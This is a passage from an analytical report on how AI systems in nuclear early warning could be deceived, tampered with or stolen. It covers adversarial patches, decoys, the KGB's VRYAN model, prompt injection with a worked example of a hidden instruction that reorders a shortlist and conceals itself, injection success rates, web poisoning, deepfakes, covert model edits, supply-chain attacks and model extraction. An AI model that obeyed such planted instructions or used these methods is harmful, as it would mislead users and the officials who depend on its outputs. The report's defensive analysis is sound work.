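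The program is much simpler than the AI agents of 2026, and the attackers had its weights and could rewrite its incoming data. Anyone who can rewrite a real command system's incoming data has already broken into the network. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a later RAND study, point out that such an intruder could also launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly notes that, for someone with access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An attacker who hasn't broken in has to alter the objects and signals that the sensors observe.

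### Patterns seen from above

An adversary would usually try to deceive a camera-based system with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to confuse image recognition. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep with patches attached around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They tested three models that detect vehicles from above, and designed the patches with full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to images by computer, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patches confused the models at low altitude, and in one case a model detected the Jeep as two separate objects. But above about 100 feet the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared.

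Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that fooling a sensor at realistic distances would take patterns at least as large as football fields, which no vehicle could carry. They add that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to track the vehicle. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

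The football-field estimate is also rough because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers, which varies with the camera as well as the distance. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre patch is about 36 pixels wide. At 30 centimetres per pixel, about what the best commercial satellites deliver, it is fewer than 7 pixels wide, which preserves very little of the pattern. A sharper camera makes the launcher easier to recognise, but it also captures more of the detail that makes the patch work.

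Two studies from 2026 tested newer patches, with mixed results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a widely used detector called YOLOv3, again with full knowledge of the model. In computer tests, their best design was a set of strips around the car, which lowered the detector's confidence that an object was there by 85.51 per cent on average. In real aerial images, a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres worked better than the strips, reducing confidence to roughly 20 to 34 per cent of its normal level. Whether that large a drop hides a car depends on how much confidence the detector requires before it reports one. Simulating different weather while designing the patches did not reliably improve them.

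The other study found a much smaller effect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn which colours their printer could reproduce, then designed roof decals within those limits. They also compared each decal with a control of the same size. Much of the decals' apparent success against detectors came from covering part of the vehicle, which any object would do. After they subtracted this effect, no detector's failure rate rose by more than 2.6 percentage points. Some models that label an image pixel by pixel did worse, with a rise of 12 points in one case.

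Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they tested printed decals in the real world. But the test could only rule out success rates above 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the decals may have worked as well as predicted. Together with the Jeep experiment, the test still suggests that results from edited images greatly overstate how well a printed pattern works when viewed from the air. Even Woo and Lee's result, the most favourable to the attacker, involved a known image-recognition model and an ordinary car, not an unknown military system looking for a missile launcher.

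### Radar and radio

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from radar pulses that a moving aircraft or satellite sends out, and it works through cloud and in darkness. Paint and printed colours do little against it, so the attacker has to change how an object reflects radio waves. The simplest way is to use a corner reflector, a three-sided piece of metal that sends a pulse straight back and shows up as a bright spot.

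Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors one foot wide on military vehicles. Placing one at the centre of each vehicle cut a model's score for locating and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score back to 56. The reflectors' bright spots also attract attention, so an analyst might send a camera to look more closely.

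Retraining helps only after the defender has noticed the trick, and that may be too late if the adversary saves it for a crisis. But the evidence for such tricks is still limited. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studied simulated reflectors, notes that nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on target recognition in radar images. Armed forces have long deceived radar by other means. A transmitter that records radar pulses and sends back altered copies can put false objects into a radar image, and these may fool human analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues mention this method and note that the deceiver would need to track the radar very accurately, but they leave its assessment to specialists.

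A system that judges an opponent's intentions may also draw on intercepted radio transmissions, and an adversary could try to disguise these or send misleading ones. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, explain why this is harder than editing an image. A signal weakens and its phase shifts as it travels, so a carefully shaped distortion may arrive altered. The attacker also cannot send test signals to the other side's model and see its outputs.

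Simple methods may work better than sophisticated ones. Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to test a system that identifies people by their voices. It was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered speech. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent with a sophisticated adversarial distortion, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the sophisticated method, which was originally meant to fool software that transcribes speech. But that method also required the model's weights, and it stopped working when the researchers sent the recordings over a real radio link.

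### The tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known attempt to confuse image recognition around nuclear forces uses old tyres. In 2023, satellite images of the Engels-2 air base in Russia showed tyres on the wings and bodies of strategic bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and have also fired conventional ones at Ukraine. The War Zone, a military news site, counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres. Because Ukraine had just announced that it had modified its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, the site suspected that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored picture of the target.

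A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the same trick at a public event transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). If someone puts tyres on top of a plane's wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore called this a classic unclassified example, didn't name Russia in that passage and gave no test results. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* therefore reads too much into the remark when it treats it as official confirmation of Russia's motive. The remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse some recognition models, but little evidence about whether they have ever protected a bomber from an attack.

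Moore worried mainly about how slowly the armed forces correct such errors. If retraining a model takes six months, the adversary can fool it again the next day by replacing the tyres with something else. Central Command was about to test tools that would let its own staff label new images and retrain models without an engineer. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic, estimating that software updates take hours once a countermeasure is ready. But they acknowledge that noticing the deception can take much longer, since an attack that hides something is designed to leave no sign.

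In October 2024, DroneXL (2024), relaying the Barents Observer, reported that Russia still had up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base. Russia may have kept using them because they worked, or only because old tyres cost almost nothing. Ukraine's drone attack on Olenya in June 2025 damaged several bombers, but human pilots steered those drones by video for much of the flight, so the attack was a weak test of whether tyres can deceive image recognition.

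Putting tyres on a plane's wings requires no gradients or knowledge of the model. The tyres make the plane look unlike those in the training images, which presumably had bare wings. A person would still recognise it as a plane.

### Decoys

Zhang and colleagues studied only how to hide objects and left decoys for future work. This is a serious gap for nuclear forces, because a state can protect its mobile launchers by using decoys to give the other side too many targets to shoot at.

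Suppose a state has 100 launchers and sets out 300 decoys. A rival's model flags 90 per cent of the real launchers and 20 per cent of the decoys, which gives 90 + 60 = 150 targets. At three warheads per target, Geist and Lohn's figure for one kind of submarine attack, the rival needs 450 warheads and still misses ten launchers. If the state improves its decoys and the model flags 60 per cent of them, there are 90 + 180 = 270 targets and the rival needs 810 warheads. The model still finds 90 per cent of the real launchers, but its output is much less useful.

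Decoys fool people too. In the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews from the American-led coalition reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's survey of the war later found that most, if not all, of the objects they hit were probably decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks. A model trained on those aircrews' labels would have learned their mistakes.

Missiles can also carry decoys. Above the atmosphere, no air slows light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Software has to tell them apart by differences in temperature, rotation or radar reflection, which the attacker can reduce by hiding the warhead inside a balloon too. These decoys are more useful for getting past missile defences than for preventing a warning, because infrared satellites have already detected the rocket launch.

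Combining different sensors makes deception harder, but a physical decoy may fool several at once. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) studied systems that help people operate ships remotely. Its design, which was tested at sea, compares camera images, radar and the positions that ships broadcast by radio. At best, it eliminated the losses from adversarial patches and from false signals, and cut by 35 per cent the losses from attacks that combined several kinds of small alteration. But a simpler system that only merged the data could still be fooled. An attacker placed a small object, such as a buoy, in the water where the camera and radar would detect it, and broadcast a ship's position to match.

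A decoy missile launcher could work the same way. A full-size metal vehicle with a warm engine and a working radio gives the camera, radar, infrared sensor and radio receiver the kinds of signals they would pick up from a real launcher, whereas a pattern printed on a roof has no effect on radar.

### What a nuclear-armed state could overcome

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that older methods are often cheaper and more effective. Their experiments were small and used models that are now dated, but the 2026 patch studies also found a gap between computer tests and real-world results. Adversaries' use of tyres suggests that they have reached the same conclusion about cheap methods. However, most of the obstacles the researchers faced would be less severe for a state with a nuclear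 arsenal than for researchers with basic equipment.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary cannot control the angle from which the other side's sensors view a target. That is largely true of drones and aircraft, but satellites follow predictable orbits, so a state can calculate when one will pass and from what direction. It can then move its launchers between passes or arrange a display for a particular pass. This becomes harder as more satellites shorten the gaps between passes.

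A state can also deal with weather, light and distance by testing. It owns the launchers and the land they drive on, and it can photograph them in every season with its own aircraft, satellites and radars. Haze and blurring affect a camouflage net or a decoy much less than a printed patch, because the net or decoy doesn't need a precise pattern. Decoys cost more if they have to fool several kinds of sensor, since each decoy then needs the right heat, radar reflection and radio traffic. But a state that already spends billions on a missile force can afford some good decoys, or tunnels that hide the real launchers from all the sensors.

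The other side's image processing is a much harder unknown to overcome. The adversary does not know which model the other side uses, how the software crops and rescales images before they reach the model, or how the system turns the model's score into an alert. More importantly, it gets no feedback. The owner of bombers at an air base in wartime can at least see whether missiles hit them, but a state that disguises a launcher in peacetime cannot tell whether its rival missed the launcher or found it and kept quiet. The participants in Geist and Lohn's third workshop may have had this problem in mind when they discussed how to stop an enemy from using AI to find their missiles and proposed attacking its sensors and communications instead of the AI.

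Faking a nuclear attack is harder than hiding a launcher. The forger would have to produce a heat source as intense as a rocket's, in a plausible place and climbing at the right speed, and then give ground radars something to track. The simplest way to do all this is to launch a rocket, and imitating a large attack would take many of them. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked enough like a submarine-launched missile to Russian radar operators that the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. The launch was not meant to deceive them, and the alarm ended within minutes, once they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

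## How could false reports and planted text mislead the system?

A system that judges an opponent's intentions works mostly from text, such as agents' reports, intercepted messages, speeches and news. The Soviet Union built an early system of this kind in the 1970s. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence headquarters demanded alarming reports, so some officers abroad sent ones they did not believe.

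### The KGB's computer model

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a partly declassified US review, describes a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed to compare Soviet and American power. The KGB called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they expected measuring the balance of power to give them warning of war. The database reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data.

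The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its experts believed the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and would have liked 70, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would warn the political leaders that the country's security could not be guaranteed. A partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. However, the Advisory Board found no evidence that the leaders had made any plans based on the score, and could not tell how much it influenced them. The Board suspected that a seemingly scientific number appealed to the leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

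The KGB also wanted direct signs of an attack. Its head, Yuri Andropov, introduced Operation RYaN to his officers at a secret meeting in March 1981, according to a document published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the operation using East German secret police files. Officers abroad checked blood bank stocks and watched the White House car park. By 1986 the catalogue of warning signs had grown to 292. From February 1983, officers in NATO countries had to send a report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

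None of the political officers at the KGB's London station who watched for signs of a surprise attack believed that one was imminent. According to the Advisory Board, the station sent alarmist reports anyway to satisfy headquarters in Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer there who was secretly working for Britain, called the result a "vicious circle", in which headquarters demanded alarming reports, was alarmed by them and demanded more.

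A toy calculation shows how such a feedback loop exaggerates a threat. Suppose officers see 10 real warning signs a month, and pressure from headquarters makes them add exaggerated ones equal in number to 80 per cent of the previous month's total. The monthly total, x, eventually settles at 50, the solution of x = 10 + 0.8x, which is five times the real number. If an adversary also plants two false signs every month, the total eventually rises by 10, to 60.

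It is unknown how much the exaggerated reports lowered VRYAN's score, because the Advisory Board did not have the list of data elements and some of the decline probably reflected real Soviet weakness. The reports' effect on the people at headquarters is better documented, though historians still disagree about how close the war scare came to causing a war.

The Soviets were deceiving themselves, and an adversary could have exploited this. Through Gordievsky, Britain knew many of the signs that Moscow was looking for and could have staged some of them or avoided showing them. Double agents were another possible channel for false material. The FBI noted that some under American control had given the other side documents that could suggest preparations for a pre-emptive attack. The review doesn't say whether anyone meant to frighten Moscow, and the Advisory Board did not investigate the American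 deception programmes of the time. By August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence was telling the East Germans about "the problem of not getting deceived". But the monthly reports continued until April 1989, long after relations with the West had improved.

### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model could now read all those reports directly, without officers having to turn them into numbers. This would expose it to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a document so that a language model reading it follows them.

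Suppose a volunteer at a village fair uses a language model to shortlist recipes for a cake competition:

1. The volunteer types an instruction to list the three most original recipes.
2. The software pastes all 40 recipes below the instruction and gives the model the whole thing as a single text.
3. One competitor has added a line in white letters on a white background, which tells the reader to put the lemon cake first and not to mention the line.
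4. The model splits the text into tokens and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. In training, it learned to continue such texts by doing what the instructions in them ask. The hidden line is also an instruction, so it makes an answer that begins with the lemon cake more likely.
5. The volunteer gets an ordinary-looking list with the lemon cake at the top.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) compares this with a similar attack on databases. Programmers can stop the database attack by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it processes the volunteer's instruction and the competitor's recipe as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the outside text and train the model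 to ignore any instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A differently designed model might keep instructions and data apart.

### How often prompt injection works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models of the time. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model do something harmful and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

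One of the competition's scenarios closely resembles intelligence work. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a summary that looks normal but omits that message. A warning officer whose software left out one report would have as little reason to be suspicious.

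Attackers can usually try more than once. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which varied with the task. When the model wrote code, all 200 attempts failed. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have reached that level after about eight. Repeating an attack therefore helps less than the single-attempt rate suggests, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others.

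Models have improved quickly since then, but the choice of model still matters a great deal. In its 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15, on a test built from attacks made in public competitions. Among other companies' models, the best had a rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. *INFUSE* (2026), a different test published in October, found an average success rate of 19.6 per cent across models that included older and smaller ones.

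The low figures depend on the attacks in the test. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's later report, which included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, gave 4.8 per cent for the same model. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, and attackers who adapt to a defence have often defeated it.

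An adversary attacking an intelligence system would have a harder job than the competitors, who could see the conversation before writing their attack and got immediate feedback. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. But an adversary could plant the same instruction in thousands of documents and wait. The usual precaution, which David C recommends, is to limit what a model can do after it reads text from outsiders, for example by not letting it send messages. This helps less here because it would stop the model from leaking secrets but not from writing a misleading summary, which does its harm when somebody reads it.

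### Filling the web with false claims

An attacker can also mislead a language model by publishing false claims, without giving the model any instructions. The claims may enter its training data, or the model may retrieve them when it searches the web. Retrieval is much faster, since a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon.

The best-documented case is the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that a French government agency exposed more than 190 of the network's sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to influence AI systems than to attract human readers. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data.

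How well this works is disputed. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

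*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four popular chatbots, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Five per cent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get around the chatbots' safety filters.

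The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when answering narrow questions on subjects that reliable news outlets had hardly covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and think they explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does. Both explanations could be true, since a propagandist can choose a subject because nobody else has covered it. The study is small and the chatbots are now old, but it is fairly good evidence that ordinary users seldom encountered the sites' claims.

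Intelligence analysts ask more specialized questions than ordinary users, such as whether a particular brigade has left its base or what a little-known general said last week. There may be few reliable pages on these subjects, so an adversary who knows what its opponent is likely to ask could achieve more with a few well-placed articles than with 3.6 million general ones.

Openly published state media can have a similar effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gathered 118 million state-media articles and measured how common state media is in the web data used to train language models. It made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the data in Uyghur, one of several languages with little text online. When models retrieved articles that governments had written for foreign audiences, their answers to the same question differed more between languages. An analyst who asks in English and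 a colleague who asks in Russian may then get different accounts of the same crisis.

### Fabricated recordings and images

Fake video and audio can make an influential person appear to say something they never said. In June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by President Vladimir Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. It announced martial law and a general mobilisation, one of the oldest signs of a coming war. The Kremlin denied it the same day, but software that scans broadcasts and issues alerts within seconds would have had to assess the address before the denial.

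Satellite images can also be forged. In 2021, the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues used AI to make false satellite images of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, with features taken from Seattle and Beijing. It would be easier to post such a forgery online as a leaked or commercial image, where analysts and software that collects open sources may find it, than to slip it into the images a state receives from its own satellites. A state with its own satellites can photograph the place again to check, if it has time and the sky is clear.

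Fakes also make it easier to dismiss true evidence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend, because a person caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo appeared in a New Year video in 2019 after months of illness, and critics called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup, saying that the speech had deepened their doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern. Later forensic checks found no evidence of manipulation. In a nuclear crisis, a government might dismiss a genuine recording of a leader giving an assurance that no attack is coming.

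Software that detects fakes can miss some fakes and flag some genuine recordings. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of fakes and 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If 100 out of 10,000 recordings are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine recordings, so about 85 per cent of the recordings it flags are genuine. An adversary can make the detector's approval much less reliable by flooding the system with fakes, without having to make better ones. If half of the 10,000 recordings are fake, the detector passes 500 fakes and 4,750 genuine recordings, so nearly one in ten of the recordings it passes is fake, compared with about one in a thousand before.

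### What a closed network keeps out

Running the system on a classified network prevents many of these attacks. Strangers cannot email it, it cannot search the live web, and a model that follows a hidden instruction cannot send secrets over the internet. The attacker also cannot try different wordings to see which one works.

A closed network can still contain false text. Analysts bring in news articles and social media posts, and a language model may have been trained on the public web before it was installed. Much of the secret material also comes from the adversary. Intercepted messages and stolen files are valuable because the adversary wrote them, but it may have meant some of them to be found. If software copies a whole stolen file, it also copies any instructions hidden in it. An analyst who retypes only the important parts would leave out the hidden text but might still pass on a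 false claim.

VRYAN used secret data, and the exaggerated reports reached Moscow through the KGB's own channels. The United States had a similar failure before its 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and his claims reached American agencies in roughly a hundred classified reports. Software that did not trace those reports to their source would have counted one man's story as about a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

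## How could an intruder tamper with the system or steal its algorithm?

Poisoned data, disguised launchers and planted text all reach a model through channels its owner opened on purpose. An intruder instead breaks into the system or is an insider who already has access. The intruder can then tamper with the system, changing the output officers see, or copy it. Copying doesn't change how the system works, so the owner may never find out.

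### False data on a warning display

A hacker could alter data at a system's inputs, at its outputs or, as Geist and Lohn note, between the output and the display. If an intruder there raised the toy model's score for a forest fire from 0.12 to 0.95, officers would see the fire reported as a rocket, even though the model had made no mistake and would still pass every test.

There is no public record of an enemy feeding false data into a nuclear warning system, but accidents have shown that false data can make such a system report an attack that isn't happening. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack,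 and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

The false attack also appeared at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would have directed a nuclear war, but the President was not on board.

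Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a report enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the contradiction within a minute because they also received information directly from the sensors. An emergency conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, and the nuclear forces stayed at their normal alert level.

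In June 1980, a fault in the link between NORAD's computers and the other commands caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD routinely sent messages saying that 000 missiles had been launched. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, the commands' displays showed different numbers of missiles at different times, while no sensor detected any.

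Brown found the 1979 episode reassuring overall because people had caught the computer's error, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms could have gone much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. A saboteur could wait for such a moment and would also try to make the displays agree with one another.

A saboteur can produce a consistent false picture. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, played recordings of normal readings to the control room of an Iranian uranium plant while it damaged the plant's centrifuges. Doing the same to a nuclear warning system would be harder, because the satellites and radars are separate systems with separate crews, and an intruder would have to corrupt several of them at once. But if officers saw only the output of one AI that merged all the feeds, the intruder would no longer need to do that. With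 such an AI, the direct links that exposed the false attack in 1979 would be worth keeping, even if the AI were usually better than people at reading the sensors.

### Suppliers, updates and insiders

An intruder can also change the model itself. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan changed 13 of the 93 million bits (0s and 1s) that stored an image-recognition network. The network's accuracy fell from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Officers would soon notice if a warning system failed this badly, but during a crisis that might be too late.

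A subtler change could go unnoticed for years. In a 2023 demonstration, the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edit changed the model's score on a standard test by only 0.1 percentage points. The company then uploaded the model to a public library under a name one letter different from the real developer's. A defence ministry would presumably check a supplier's name more carefully, but it would not have detected the change from the test score.

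The supplier may not know that its software has been altered. In 2020, hackers whom the United States identified as Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into an update to SolarWinds's network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers chose far fewer of them to exploit further. The hackers had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the update carried the company's genuine digital signature, and customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

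Updates to an AI model are harder to inspect than updates to ordinary software. If a programmer changes ten lines of code, a colleague can read them, but retraining usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, and nobody can review those in the same way. An organisation can instead test each new version on a large set of examples, but this takes time and misses errors on inputs nobody thought to include. The pressure to retrain quickly, which Schuyler Moore described in connection with tyres on aircraft, therefore conflicts with the need to check the result.

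Insiders can get around many of these checks, just as they can with training data. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of its models. A nuclear organisation vets its staff much more thoroughly and can require two people to approve each change, much as the American military requires two people to be present when anyone handles a nuclear weapon. This works less well for software if the second person cannot tell what the change does. For example, someone approving new weights may be relying on a colleague's description of them.

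### What a thief would have to take

The best-known study of how to protect an AI from theft is a RAND report on the weights of the most advanced commercial models. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report also defines five levels of security, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states.

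The highest security level is meant to withstand operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that current methods were unlikely to secure future models that have to interact with the internet. This is a problem for companies that sell access to their models online, but a nuclear warning system has no such customers, so its owner can keep it off the internet.

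RAND's study also assumes that a model's size helps protect it from theft. The weights of the leading commercial models take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and relatively easy to notice. Nuclear systems lose this advantage because a specialised model for classifying missile tracks could be far smaller. With 50 million weights of four bytes each, it would take up 200 megabytes. It would fit easily on a memory card, and an intruder could send it over a connection of 10 megabits per second in under three minutes. A language model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take more than 18 days to send over the same connection.

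To run the model, the thief must have its weights and know its architecture, meaning how its parts connect. RAND regards the architecture as harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information, many engineers need to know it, and one of them could memorize it. The thief may also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief may also need the rest of the code, which cleans up the sensor data before it reaches the model and turns the model's scores into alerts.

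*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a companion RAND study, identifies 44 routes of attack on the ideas and methods behind AI systems. It notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away an important idea. Its main recommendation is to divide up knowledge so that few people know all of it. According to RAND, most leading AI developers may already follow the practices needed for the lower security levels. The highest levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, separate supply chains, and limits on travel and remote work, some of which might take years of preparation and government support.

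Nuclear organisations already do much of this, so they start well ahead of AI companies. One disadvantage is that they may need more copies of their software, which gives a thief more chances to steal it. A company can keep its weights in a few data centres, but a state that expects a nuclear attack may want copies of its warning software at several command posts and aboard aircraft, so that the system survives if some of them are destroyed.

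The main ways to get a copy of the algorithm are through a network break-in, an insider, a supplier or captured equipment. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, and neither seems to have involved a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted it online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Both developers had chosen to trust the outsiders who received their models. A contractor that maintains a military model, or an ally that receives a copy, would be in a similar position.

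Capture is a particular risk for models carried on weapons or sensors. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone almost intact. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials said was copied from the RQ-170. A future drone that searches for missile launchers might carry its recognition model on board so that it could keep working if its radio link were jammed. Encryption and self-erasing memory can protect the model, but the owner cannot count on them to work in every crash.

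### Rebuilding a model from its answers

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a model without stealing any files, by giving it inputs and studying its answers. Researchers call this model extraction. For the toy model it takes three questions. The thief knows that the score is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and that s is a weighted sum of brightness and climb plus a constant, but does not know the three numbers. Turning the formula round gives s = ln(score/(1 − score)), so each answer reveals one value of s:

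| Brightness | Climb | Score | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0067 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0180 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1192 | −2 |

The first row gives the constant, −5. Raising brightness by 1 adds 1 to s, and raising climb by 1 adds 3, so the weights are 1 and 3, and the thief now has an exact copy. If the system rounded its scores to two decimal places, the same three questions would give weights of about 0.7 and 2.6, and the thief would need more questions to estimate them more accurately.

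An intruder needs many more queries to copy a larger model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), copied simple models on Amazon's commercial service with as few as 650 queries, in 70 seconds. In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 3 million queries to extract a network with 100,000 weights almost perfectly. Nobody has publicly extracted all the weights of a leading language model this way, but in 2024 Carlini and another team recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. Companies then restricted the detailed outputs that had made this possible.

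Imitating a large model is more practical than copying it exactly. The imitator collects many of the model's answers and trains another model to give similar ones, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported the same month that one campaign against its Gemini model had used more than 100,000 prompts. These are the companies' own counts, and they do not show how closely the resulting models resemble the originals.

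Extraction is an unlikely way to copy a nuclear warning system, since an outsider never sees its scores. The closest an outsider could come is to stage something the sensors will notice, such as a missile test, and watch how the other side's forces react. At 50 such events a year, matching the 3 million queries in the 2020 experiment would take 60,000 years, and each visible reaction would reveal much less than an exact score. An insider with an account on the system could learn far more, as could an adversary who found out that the system was adapted from a commercial model, since anyone can query the commercial version.

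### AI that breaks into networks

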